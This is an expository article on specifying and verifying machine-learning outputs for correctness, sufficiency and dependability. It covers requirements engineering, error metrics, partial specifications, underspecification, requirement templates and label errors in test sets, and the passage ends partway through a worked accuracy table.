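# Specifying and checking the outputs of machine-learning systems for correctness, sufficiency and dependability

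## What correctness, sufficiency and dependability mean for a learned function

A machine-learning system is a computer system that gets at least part of its behaviour from data. Its developers collect examples instead of writing out rules for, say, recognising a tumour in a scan or the words in a recording. A training procedure then adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs match the examples well. People who rely on the system need to know whether its outputs are right, whether they are good enough for the job, and whether they will stay that way in use. Most of the established methods for answering these questions about ordinary software start from a written statement of what the software should do. For a learned function, that statement is usually missing or incomplete, so much of the work on checking machine-learning systems consists of finding a substitute.

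### How engineers check ordinary software

Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with what a system is for, distinguishes requirements from specifications. A requirement states what people need to be true in the world where the system operates. A specification states what the machine must do to make the requirement true. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) uses a lift as an example. The customer requires that when someone presses a button, the car comes to that floor and stops. The computer controlling the lift has no direct access to the car's position. It can only switch a motor on and off, set the motor's direction and read a sensor at each floor, so the specification may mention only these actions and readings.

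Knowledge about the building connects the two. In Jackson's example, the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds of the motor starting upwards. The sensor at a floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below that floor and 0.25 inch above it, and a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. The specification therefore only has to require the program to start the motor upwards, wait for the sensor at the right floor to come on, and switch the motor off. The car is then 8.25 inches below the floor, and it coasts 8 inches and stops 0.25 inch below it. If someone later fits a heavier car that coasts a different distance, the program will still meet its specification, but the car will stop at a different height and passengers will face a step.

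Jackson writes the relation as E, S ⊢ R, which means that the requirement (R) must follow from the properties of the environment (E) and the specification (S), with no further knowledge of the environment. Jackson and Pamela Zave developed this condition in their 1997 paper *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, and Zave describes the framework as a way to determine exactly when requirements work is complete. The statements in E, often called domain assumptions, describe the world as it is without the machine or in spite of it, in the wording of the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*. Requirements and specifications instead describe the world as people would like the machine to make it.

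Lavazza and Morasca (2021), in *Understanding and Modeling AI-Intensive System Development*, use Jackson's notation to distinguish verification from validation. In verification, developers check that the program, running on its computer, satisfies the specification. In validation, they check that the program, the computer and the environment together satisfy the requirement. Developers rarely prove either formally and instead gather evidence by testing and inspection. A system can pass verification and still fail in use. Lavazza and Morasca give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket disaster, which they attribute to an inadequate description of the horizontal speeds the rocket could reach, an error in the domain assumptions.

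### From a written program to a learned function

Training produces a learned function f, a fixed mapping from a set X of possible inputs to a set Y of possible outputs. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through an aviation case that shows what happens to the scheme of requirement and specification when part of the machine is a learned function. The system is a braking aid for aircraft on the ground. A camera films the route ahead, and a neural network (a function with many values that training adjusts) classifies each image by whether it contains a No Entry sign, which marks a restricted area. When the system confirms a sign, it warns the crew.

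It is easy to state the requirement that the crew should get a warning before the aircraft enters a restricted area. The domain assumptions are also fairly easy to state: No Entry signs mark the areas, the camera works and has been calibrated, and nothing else in the scene resembles one of the signs. The specification is harder to write. "Output 'sign' for images that contain a sign" has the right form, but a sign is a physical object and the detector receives only an array of pixels, and nobody can write the rule that connects the two.

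The missing rule corresponds to a true function g, which gives the required response to every input. The learned function f is correct on an input x when f(x) = g(x), and it generalises perfectly when this holds for every x in X. Usually, the value of g is known only for images that people have labelled, such as those used in training and testing.

Lavazza and Morasca argue that this gap comes from the problems learned models are used for, not from poor workmanship. Developers turn to these models because they cannot describe the environment well enough to write the program, and their data cover only a small part of what the environment can produce. Some inputs will therefore get the wrong output. Ordinary programs also fail on some inputs, but the cause is a mistake in the specification or the code, and in principle somebody knew what the program should have done. Kästner (2025) argues in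 *Machine Learning in Production* that developers can therefore no longer say whether a learned component is correct, and instead ask whether it works well enough, either on average over test data or inside a particular system. Kästner also qualifies the contrast, noting that formal specifications are rare in ordinary software and that engineers have long built safe systems out of unreliable parts.

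The formal condition also changes. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) describes verifying an ordinary system as proving that a system M has a property P given an environment E. For a learned model, Wing replaces E with D, a description of the data, including data the model has not yet seen. The property needs to hold only for the data distributions that will occur in the world, so somebody has to specify which those are. They also need independent grounds for trusting the description, because it may rest on the same assumptions used to build the model. Wing suggests checking the description statistically, or starting with one small enough to inspect by hand and refining it.

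Engineers write down part of this description as the operational design domain, the conditions under which they intend the system to work. For the sign detector, these might cover lighting, weather, taxiing speed and the design of the signs. Pai treats the domain as a description of the input set X, and adds that a careful description also includes how often different inputs occur.

Whether a failure counts against a system depends on its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is intended to work. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, searched simulated road scenes for cases in which an automated car did not brake properly for a pedestrian. They found failures with children, who appear small in the image, with pedestrians who crossed from left to right, and in bad weather. They count a failure against the system if the scene lies within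 the intended conditions, but they treat failures in extreme fog as a sign that the developers had not defined the limits of the domain clearly enough. Redrawing those limits is a legitimate repair, but developers can easily abuse it to remove any failure from the record by excluding the conditions that caused it. Pedestrians in fog would still need protection by some other means.

### Failure probability and error counts

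After training, most learned functions of this kind stay fixed. Give the sign detector the same image twice and it produces the same output twice, right both times or wrong both times. Pai nonetheless assigns it a probability of failure. The chance lies in the inputs, since nobody controls which image the camera will deliver next. If Pr(x) is the probability that input x occurs in use, the failure probability is the total probability of the inputs on which the function is wrong:

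Pr(failure) = Σ Pr(x), summed over every x for which f(x) ≠ g(x).

Suppose a detector is wrong on every image taken facing a low sun and right on all others. At an airport where such images make up 1 percent of the total, its failure probability is 0.01. At one whose main taxiway points west they might make up 10 percent, and the failure probability is 0.10, although f has not changed at all. A failure probability therefore means little until someone states the distribution of inputs that goes with it. (A system that also picks its outputs partly at random, as many language models do, has a second source of chance.)

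Counting outputs as right or wrong is the simplest way to score them. More generally, a loss function ℓ assigns a number to each pair of actual and required outputs, and a larger number means a worse output. The generalisation error is the expected loss over inputs as they occur in use:

Err(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), g(x))].

Pai shows that under the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, the generalisation error of a two-way classifier equals its failure probability. When the output is a quantity, such as the distance to a sign, developers commonly use the absolute or squared difference from the true value instead. The choice of loss matters because the zero-one loss gives the same weight to a missed sign and a false alarm, which a flight crew would not consider equally serious. Developers cannot compute the generalisation error exactly for any loss because they do not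 fully know the distribution of inputs, so they estimate it by the average loss on test examples not used in training.

For detectors it helps to keep the two kinds of error apart. Suppose developers run the sign detector on 1,000 labelled images, of which 100 contain a sign:

| | Sign present | No sign present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output "sign" | 90 (true positives) | 30 (false positives) | 120 |
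| Output "no sign" | 10 (false negatives) | 870 (true negatives) | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds, here 90 out of 100, or 90 percent. Precision is the share of its "sign" outputs that are right, 90 out of 120, or 75 percent. Accuracy is the share of all outputs that are right, here 96 percent. It is the least informative of the three in this case, because a detector that always output "no sign" would reach 90 percent accuracy with a recall of zero. Precision also has a weakness, because it depends on how common signs are. If only 10 images in 1,000 contained a sign, and the detector made each kind of error at the same rate as before, it would find 9 signs and raise about 33 false alarms, for a precision of roughly 21 percent.

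All these figures describe the model, but the aircraft carries a component, which Pai defines as one or more models implemented in hardware and software, together with any processing they need before and after them. In the braking aid, the later processing confirms a sign only when enough images in a short sequence yield a detection. One missed image will rarely affect the confirmation, but a run of misses can prevent it. The same measures may apply to the model and the component, but with different values, and a requirement on one does not carry over unchanged to the other. Developers can verify that the network reaches a stated recall on representative images. They need validation to establish whether that recall gives the crew their warning in time, which depends on the rest of the component, the aircraft and the airport.

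### The three properties

Here, a single output is correct when it agrees with the response required for its input. For example, when an image contains a No Entry sign and the detector outputs "sign", that output is correct.

Sufficiency is a property of the outputs as a whole. They are sufficient if they are good enough for what a particular system has to do with them. A recall of 90 percent per image may well be sufficient in the braking aid, where the component combines several images and the pilots are also watching for signs. Pai treats the alert as an additional layer of protection for a distracted crew. The same recall would be alarming if stopping the aircraft depended on a single image and nobody was watching for signs.

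Dependability comes from older work on computing systems in general. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines it as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted" and groups five attributes under it: availability, reliability, safety, integrity and maintainability. Its second definition, meant as a criterion for deciding whether a system is dependable, is the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. For the sign detector, dependability means that the crew can rely on its alerts across the conditions of use and over the years, as cameras age and airports repaint their signs.

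The word "justifiably" in the first definition excludes a detector that never failed but that nobody had tested, because nobody would have grounds for trusting it. Sufficiency of evidence is the separate question of whether the tests and proofs justify the claim. Avižienis and colleagues also allow that a service can fail either by departing from its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. The second kind of failure can easily occur with learned functions, since developers often have only a partial specification, which constrains the outputs without determining the right one for every input.

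These are working definitions, and other fields use the terms differently. The third edition of the *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline*, from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), applies "sufficiency" to the analysis of the problem and the design of the data, "correctness" to the trained model, and "reliability" to the underlying software. The first edition used "dependability" instead of "reliability". In fairness research, "sufficiency" is the requirement that, among people who receive the same score, the true outcome should not depend on which group they belong to.

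Each of the three properties can hold where another fails. Suppose a second learned function estimates the distance to a sign as a range, and any range that contains the true distance is correct. The output "between 5 and 500 metres" would almost always be correct, but it would not help a crew decide whether to brake. A function can also be sufficient despite many incorrect outputs, such as the 40 errors in the table, if the system using it tolerates them. A detector can be dependable but insufficient. If it works reliably in daylight, switches off at dusk and shows the crew that it is off, its users have good reason to trust it within its stated limits, but it is insufficient for an airport with night traffic.

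The most dangerous combination is a good average with the failures concentrated in one condition. Suppose that 10 of the 100 sign images in the table came from taxiing towards a low sun, and that the detector missed 8 of them. Recall is then 20 percent in low sun and about 98 percent everywhere else, while the overall figure is still 90 percent. Combining successive images will not help much, because they share the same glare, which also makes it harder for the pilots to see the signs. An operator who looked only at the overall figure could judge the outputs sufficient, but would have no justification for trusting them on a clear evening, when the sun is low. Kästner describes the same pattern among groups of users, where poor results for a group that is scarce in the test data hardly lower the overall accuracy, and cites a voice assistant that misidentified more words when the speakers were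 Black.

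## Why the required behaviour is hard to write down

Nobody can write a rule that picks out a No Entry sign from an array of pixels, even though these signs are made to a fixed pattern. Pedestrians are harder to specify because they have no fixed pattern. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, try two conditions. The first is that an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and standing up, is very probably a pedestrian, but this misses a person in a wheelchair or one whose head is out of view. The second is that an object eight feet tall or more is very probably not a pedestrian, but this fails to exclude many shorter objects that are not pedestrians either.

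Lengthening the definition of "pedestrian" adds words such as "leg" and "torso", which are just as hard to define in terms of pixels. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. The people who label training images also have no fixed definition to work from, and Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) note in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* that the labels are inconsistent as a result.

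Even rules of conduct that are already written down can be too imprecise for a machine. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur et al., 2022) uses the UK Highway Code as an example. Rule 163 tells a driver who has overtaken to return to the left promptly, without cutting in. A machine would need a distance or a time gap, and the right one depends on the speeds, the road surface and what the other driver expects. The Code also asks drivers not to pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down. Whether a car obeys that rule depends partly on the other driver, so developers have to make an assumption about how other people drive, and their safety argument fails if the assumption is wrong. Human drivers can follow these rules because instructors spend much of their time on the special cases, and the driving test checks that learners interpret the rules in the same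 way.

Many standard checks can't be used without a specification. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, assumes that engineers can completely specify each component's safety requirements. Salay and Czarnecki scored the methods it recommends, giving double weight to the highly recommended ones. Without a specification, only about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods apply, even if engineers can read how the model works. If there is a specification but engineers can't read the model, 97 percent of the testing methods apply but only 26 percent of the verification methods do. A neural network trained purely from examples has no specification and can't be read in this way.

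### Training data as the requirement

Banks and Ashmore (2019) argue in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* that training data should get the same scrutiny as low-level software requirements. They start from aircraft software, where engineers break high-level requirements (what the design must do) into low-level ones (how to implement it) until a programmer can turn each into code without guessing. Nobody writes the low-level requirements for a learned component, whose behaviour comes from the training data, together with the learning algorithm and the structure of the model. Banks and Ashmore therefore regard the data as an abstract form of those requirements.

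The attraction is that engineers then have something to inspect, and an existing standard to inspect it against. DO-178C, a key safety document for aircraft software, sets seven conditions for low-level requirements. Banks and Ashmore turn them into nine areas where developers need confidence in the data:

- It relates to the intent of the high-level requirements.
- It does not contain bias.
- There is enough of it, and it is varied enough.
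- It is correct in form and in meaning.
- It covers abnormal conditions as well as normal ones.
- It is consistent with itself.
- It conforms to standards.
- It is compatible with the computer that will run the model.
- It is verifiable.

One fictional example is a drone that must detect when it has landed on an unprepared strip. A network reads accelerations, airspeed and height, and classifies the drone as in the air, on approach, landing or landed. To cover abnormal conditions, the data should include cases in which the altimeter reads 100 feet while every other sensor indicates a landing. Checking the data for consistency can expose a design fault. A very smooth landing in wet conditions may produce almost the same readings as flight, so nearly identical inputs have different labels. More training cannot separate them, so the drone may need another sensor.

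Banks and Ashmore acknowledge that their comparison with DO-178C suggests the nine areas are necessary but does not show that they are sufficient. Salay and Czarnecki object to treating training data as a specification: "A training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification." A specification can cover infinitely many cases, whereas a training set covers only the cases in it and may under-represent the rare, dangerous ones. If the data are the requirement, a model that reproduces a labelling mistake has met the requirement, and developers can only call the label wrong by appealing to some other idea of what the system should do.

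### Partial specifications

Salay and Czarnecki's own proposal is to write down whatever part of the behaviour people can state and to leave the rest to training. A partial specification has a precondition on inputs and a postcondition on input and output together, and it must hold for every possible input x:

if pre(x) holds, then post(x, f(x)) holds.

A complete specification allows exactly one output for each legal input, while a partial one allows at least one. For a pedestrian detector, a description of a standing body is a sufficient condition, meaning that the detector must output "yes" for any input that meets it. A height limit is a necessary condition, meaning that the detector may output "yes" only if the object is under eight feet tall.

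Developers can also specify how outputs should respond to changes in the input. An invariant is a change t to the input x that should not affect the output of the model f, so that f(t(x)) = f(x). For example, moving the content of an image one pixel to the right should not stop a model from recognising a pedestrian. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (2022) extends this to properties that relate any number k of runs of the model. Its language, Nomos, combines a precondition on the inputs, Python code that calls the model, and a postcondition on the results. The examples include a property over two runs for hotel reviews and one over twenty runs for a simulated lunar lander. Developers can test such properties without knowing the right answer for any input. However, a model can satisfy every invariant and still be wrong, as a detector that always outputs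 "no pedestrian" would.

The best argument for partial specifications is that they have many uses. Developers can use them to generate or check training data, choose a type of model, penalise violations during training, verify the trained model, and monitor its outputs in operation. Sometimes developers can replace a requirement with a stricter one that they can specify completely. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that telling objects from empty space may be enough to avoid obstacles, which an ordinary program could do while the learned detector handles the finer distinctions. When the detector has low confidence, a simple rule could treat anything under eight feet tall as a pedestrian.

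The main weakness is the grounding problem, which is that a program has to find the legs in an image before it can check whether the image meets the description of a standing body. Salay and Czarnecki propose describing bodies by a wire-frame model, which a program can compare with the pixels, but the method they cite for this still learns part of the model from examples. It is also hard to define what a sufficient partial specification would contain, according to a survey by Shahbeigi and Hawkins, although they conclude that partial specification is viable. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) ranks specification strategies by how much safety they would give if they succeeded. Level 0 has no safety specification, level 3 has handwritten specifications for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise, and level 6 has handwritten specifications for comprehensive properties that take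 substantial effort to formalise. Specifications become harder to write as systems work in more general and open-ended settings.

### Human performance as the standard

Berry, in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, specifies how closely the system must match people instead of defining the concept. If only people can do a task, what they do in practice counts as correct. The specification consists of measures such as recall and precision, acceptable values for them, and the facts about the context that explain those values. Berry treats the average recall and precision of the experts who label the reference images as what is humanly achievable, and takes the acceptable values from these averages.

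Berry compares two stop-sign detectors. One collects images for training, and people check its output. Given 1,000 images, of which 200 contain a stop sign, it returns 400, and 190 of those are right. Its recall is 95 percent and its precision only 47.5 percent, but people have to check 400 images instead of 1,000. The other detector runs in an autonomous vehicle, where nobody has time to check its output and a false alarm can cause a needless stop and a rear-end collision. The same model with the same scores could be acceptable in the first job and unacceptable in the second, so the specification has to include the context in which the model will be used.

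This threshold rests on the reasoning that people should keep doing a life-critical task if a machine does it worse. Applying it takes judgement, as Berry acknowledges, for example when a system just misses one threshold and beats the others. The human figure of about 99 percent for stop signs is also Berry's estimate and needs testing. A vehicle whose detector matches human recall and precision could still have more accidents than a human driver, contrary to what Berry argues, if the detector misses signs at busy junctions and people miss them on empty roads.

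### Equal scores, different functions

Functions with the same average score can get different inputs wrong. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed how much such functions can differ in practice in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process underspecified if it can return many functions that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The process then returns one of these functions more or less arbitrarily.

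In their best-known experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. They also trained 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, from the same starting checkpoint. Then they ran stress tests, which probe behaviour that the ordinary test does not cover. Some used corrupted versions of the test images, and another, ObjectNet, used photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

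| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on the corrupted ones. Two copies with almost the same accuracy gave different answers for 16 percent of the images even on the ordinary test, and for 51 percent on ObjectNet.

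D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a more familiar failure, in which the training data teach every model the same wrong lesson. For example, surgeons draw ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, and any model that scores well on such data will learn to use the marks. Copies trained on the same data should then fail in the same way. Both effects appear in the table. All the ResNet-50 copies lost more than 50 points on pixelated images, and the copies varied little compared with that loss.

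The medical results are closer to real use but statistically weaker. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data, although that test had only 287 images. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration (the match between predicted and actual rates of disease) on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the fifth. For a model of skin conditions, accuracy varied more between copies on some skin types than overall. Two skin types stood out, but chance could easily explain the result for one, and the paper describes the other result as exploratory. For BERT, an early language model, the random seed affected how much a copy relied on gender stereotypes.

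These models are now old, but later research has made the idea more precise. Researchers often call a set of equally good models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it as all models whose test error lies within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's, and audits the individual decisions on which they disagree. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes how many such models there are, how far their predictions differ, and how far they rely on different features of the input. It also notes that repeated training finds only the models that a given procedure can reach, so an experiment with 50 seeds may understate the variety. The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the model during training, is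 another hidden choice besides the seed, and *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) examines its effect on financial forecasts.

Other work looks for ways to choose among equally accurate models. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalises the smallest stress test that can decide between two models that fit the same data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead narrows the set of candidates during training. Partial specifications can also help, since a required property can rule out some of the candidates. D'Amour and colleagues' results suggest that enforcing such properties need not reduce ordinary test performance.

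### How the wording of a requirement changes

If a score does not determine the function, a requirement has to specify more than that the component should work. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) begins with a requirement in EARS, a widely used set of sentence templates: when lane markings are visible, the detector shall output their positions to the lane tracker. A detector would satisfy this requirement even if every position it output were wrong by two metres. The requirement also does not define "visible" or specify whether one missed image in a thousand is a violation.

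Their replacement, developed at the University of York, has a field for each missing piece. The example in the right-hand column uses invented figures.

| Field | What it states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The part of the operational design domain in which the requirement applies | On a motorway in dry daylight, |
| Condition | What brings the requirement into force | when a lane marking is within 40 metres, |
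| Metric | The quantity to measure | the sideways error in its detected position |
| Relation and acceptance criterion | The limit on that quantity | shall not exceed 0.3 metres |
| Number of inputs | The stretch of images over which to judge it | for more than 10 images in a row, |
| Probability of failure | How often a violation may occur | with a failure probability below 1 in 100,000 per hour, |
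| Confidence | The uncertainty attached to the requirement | at 95 percent confidence. |

The number of consecutive errors matters because the lane tracker can bridge a short gap, but a long run of errors can take the car out of its lane. In the case study, the figures follow from a safety target for the whole vehicle. Different mistakes also need separate requirements. Shahbeigi and colleagues consider a false marking more dangerous when it lies between the car and the real marking than when it lies beyond the real one.

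Engineers fill in the context field by dividing the operational design domain into partial operational domains. They might start with sunny weather, add rain, and continue until the parts together cover everything relevant to the detector. They also record the attributes they leave out, such as air temperature, so that others can check the decision. Dividing the domain makes it harder to overlook poor performance in one condition when the average is good, but only if somebody recognises that the condition matters.

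The confidence field is the least developed part of the template. Shahbeigi and colleagues describe it as two different quantities: how often a condition must hold, and uncertainty about the requirement, including its failure probability. They leave the details to later work. The template also does not solve the grounding problem, because somebody still has to decide which streaks of paint are lane markings.

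### Tools for finding and formalising requirements

Engineers rarely think of every relevant condition in advance. Bennaceur and colleagues, whose simulated braking failures were described earlier, use failures to find the missing conditions. Their framework, REAL, treats each failure within the intended domain as a counterexample to the claim that the specification and the domain assumptions guarantee the requirement. Engineers group the failures by cause, such as small pedestrians, poor contrast or fog. They then change the system, the requirement or the stated domain, and search for failures again.

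In the experiments, a model with a better score could still fail to meet the requirement. A larger pedestrian detector raised a standard accuracy measure from 0.47 to 0.55, but it took 28 percent longer to process each image, and the car still braked too late at short distances. Further training on 1,000 examples of children cut collisions in the scenarios that had failed before from 100 percent to zero in normal weather, whereas training on 50 failure examples made little difference. In another version, the car began to brake gently at 30 percent detection confidence and braked fully above 85 percent, which reduced collisions with children to 2 in 25 runs. The revised requirement set limits on visibility, thresholds for delay and confidence, and weaker guarantees where detection was uncertain.

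The remedies are standard, and Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim to have isolated what REAL contributes. They tested one simplified system in simulation, without real stakeholders or a comparison with another method for developing requirements.

Once engineers know what to require, they can use other tools to remove ambiguity from the wording. FRET, an open-source tool from NASA, translates restricted English into formulas of temporal logic, which describe how events follow one another in time. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, added a field for probability. An engineer can now require that the system detect any runway incursion during automatic take-off at the next time step with probability above 0.99.

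The position of the probability in a requirement matters. Suppose incursions occur in 0.5 percent of take-offs and the detector never detects any. The statement "if there is an incursion, the system detects it" is true of the other 99.5 percent of take-offs, because no incursion occurs in those. This useless detector would therefore satisfy a requirement that the whole statement hold with probability above 0.99. Mavridou and colleagues place the probability after the condition, so that it applies only when an incursion occurs.

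FRET could express 334 of the 391 requirements collected in the study, or about 85 percent, including all 21 from an industrial project on aircraft taxiing, take-off and landing. Most of the rest needed forms of timing that FRET lacks, such as an event between 0.5 and 2 time units from now. The 85 percent probably overstates how much of ordinary practice the tool could handle, because the study included only requirements that its target logic could express. Automated checks of the translations caught errors that are easy to miss by eye, and confirming the meaning of the 21 industrial requirements took about 30 hours of discussion with the industrial partner. In one published example, the English version gives the probability threshold as "0.99%" and the structured version gives it as 0.9999.

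A precise formula can still contain undefined terms. One of the industrial requirements is that the system's estimate should equal the true value whenever conditions are ideal. FRET easily translates this into a formula, but engineers have to decide which conditions are ideal and determine the true value.

Language models can do some of the drafting. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) proposes REACT, a tool in which a language model turns a requirement in ordinary English into several candidates in restricted English, one for each plausible reading. The tool then exposes the ambiguity by showing the engineer scenarios in which the candidates differ, and the engineer accepts or rejects them until one reading is left. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats models as assistants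 whose drafts need independent checks, such as whether the requirements contradict one another and whether each traces back to a need of the system.

There is still little evidence for these methods. *Fighting AI with AI* is a research proposal with a worked example but no measured evaluation, and Zheng and colleagues set out an agenda. The probabilistic FRET team reports that in one project, translating English into restricted English and then into logic was significantly more accurate than translating it directly into logic, but gives no figures. The 18 to 43 percent improvement the team cites in support comes from a paper on translating program code.

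The REACT example also shows how the grounding problem can return after the formal work is complete. The requirement is that a NASA rover, once on a path, eventually reaches a traffic cone. To monitor this, the tool has to decide whether each camera image shows a cone. It uses CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption, and counts a cone as present when the score is above 0.4. The formula is exact, but its meaning depends on a second learned function and a threshold, which both need their own justification.

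## Judging individual outputs when the right answer is uncertain or unknown

A well-worded requirement doesn't settle whether a particular output meets it. Testers call any means of deciding this a test oracle. For a traffic light, the oracle can be one rule: if the light is yellow, its next state must be red. Litton, Drusinsky and Michael (2024) give this example in *Discovering Decision Manifolds to Assure Trusted Autonomous Systems* and require an oracle to decide immediately and unambiguously whether a behaviour is right. Engineers can list and check every state of a traffic light, but they can't do this for an automated car because nobody can fully model the surroundings it will meet. A fairly mature car also fails so rarely that test drives are unlikely to produce the failures that matter.

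The test oracle problem is the lack of a usable way to tell whether an output is correct. It arises wherever a system works in surroundings its developers do not control, such as road traffic or a railway line. *Testing ML-based Systems* (Grossmann, Wiesbrock and Motta, 2021) calls these open-context problems and concludes that validation becomes more important because verification cannot give a full guarantee.

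Litton and colleagues propose learning the oracle from data. They search a driving simulator for behaviour on both sides of the boundary between correct and incorrect, then train a classifier on records of those runs. The classifier can judge new behaviour, including behaviour in operation. But it is also a learned function, so someone has to measure its error rate.

More commonly, developers ask people for the right answers for a sample of inputs. Where people can't supply them, developers can check whether several outputs are compatible with one another.

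### How people make reference labels

A reference label is the answer that testers treat as right for a given input. *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a method for labelling products in online shops, sets out the conventional scale of label quality. Trusted experts check gold-standard labels by hand and settle any conflicts. Silver-standard labels rest on agreement among several annotators or on a very reliable automatic procedure, without a full human check. Bronze-standard labels come from rules of thumb, dictionary lookups or weak models. SynthAVE's own labels have an estimated error rate of 2.1 percent, which places them near the top of the silver band.

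Even careful people can label the same item differently at different times. In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) call the shift in a labeller's idea of a category as they see more examples "concept evolution". Nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they agreed with their own earlier labels only 81 percent of the time, and the change was statistically significant for six of them. A model that perfectly matched each expert's first set of labels would have scored about 81 percent, on average, against the same expert's second set. Kulesza and colleagues found that people label more consistently when they can sort examples into groups and tag them before committing to a category.

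People also interpret the same instructions differently. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) argues that writing complete guidelines is often impractical, even for concepts that seem simple. Screening out careless workers doesn't help, because conscientious ones will also disagree if the guidelines are ambiguous.

Experts who write both the question and the answer make mistakes too. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of expert-written questions for language models, required contributors to write out a full solution to each question, although neither the models nor the other contributors saw it during the evaluation. Several contributors found that their answer was wrong while writing the solution. Many also revised their questions, and sometimes their answers, after reading the models' replies. Such revision catches real errors, but it makes the reference answers less independent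 of the models they will be used to judge.

### Label errors in standard test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets. Checking every label by hand would have been too expensive, so they first used confident learning to pick out suspicious ones. For each item, a model that has not trained on it gives a probability for each possible class. The method uses these probabilities to estimate how often items of one true class carry the label of another, and therefore what share of all labels is wrong. It then flags that share of the items, starting with those where the given label looks least likely compared with the best alternative.

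Five crowd workers then looked at each flagged item, or at a sample of them for the two largest sets. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. Some of the results were:

| Test set | Content | Flagged items checked | Confirmed errors | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
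| AudioSet | Sound clips | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% |

The label error rate averaged at least 3.3 percent across the ten sets. On average, 49 percent of the flagged labels were correct, so the method saves work but cannot replace the human check.

Flagging suspect labels also misses errors. Experts reviewed 1,934 ImageNet images, about half of them unflagged, and spent 67 seconds on each, compared with 5 seconds for crowd workers. They found problems with 16 percent of the unflagged labels, which would bring the total share of problem labels in ImageNet to around 20 percent. In more than half of these cases, the image fitted both the given label and another one, so the problem was that only one label was allowed per image.

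Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models on the full test set, but it almost reversed their ranking on the mislabelled images alone. On those images, NASNet, a large model, ranked first against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models learn the labellers' habitual mistakes, or that researchers chose these models' designs partly by their scores on the faulty labels. The team then removed correctly labelled images at random to simulate a noisier test set. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 once mislabelled images made up about 9 percent of the set, up from 2.9 percent originally.

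The way the images were chosen may partly explain the reversal. ImageNet labels were flagged using ResNet-50's predictions, and an image counted as correctable only if the workers preferred the alternative label that this process proposed. This gave models that resemble ResNet-50 an advantage on these images.

### What a measured 97 percent can mean

Suppose a test set has 1,000 items, 30 of them with wrong labels, and a model agrees with the label on 970. Its measured accuracy is 97 percent. Its true accuracy depends on how many of the 30 wrong labels the model repeats. Each one it repeats is a real mistake that the test counts as right. And since the total number of disagreements is fixed at 30, each one also means a further real mistake on a correctly labelled item. For a task with two possible answers:

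| Wrong labels the model repeats | Mistakes counted as right | Mistakes counted as wrong | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 98% |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 96% |
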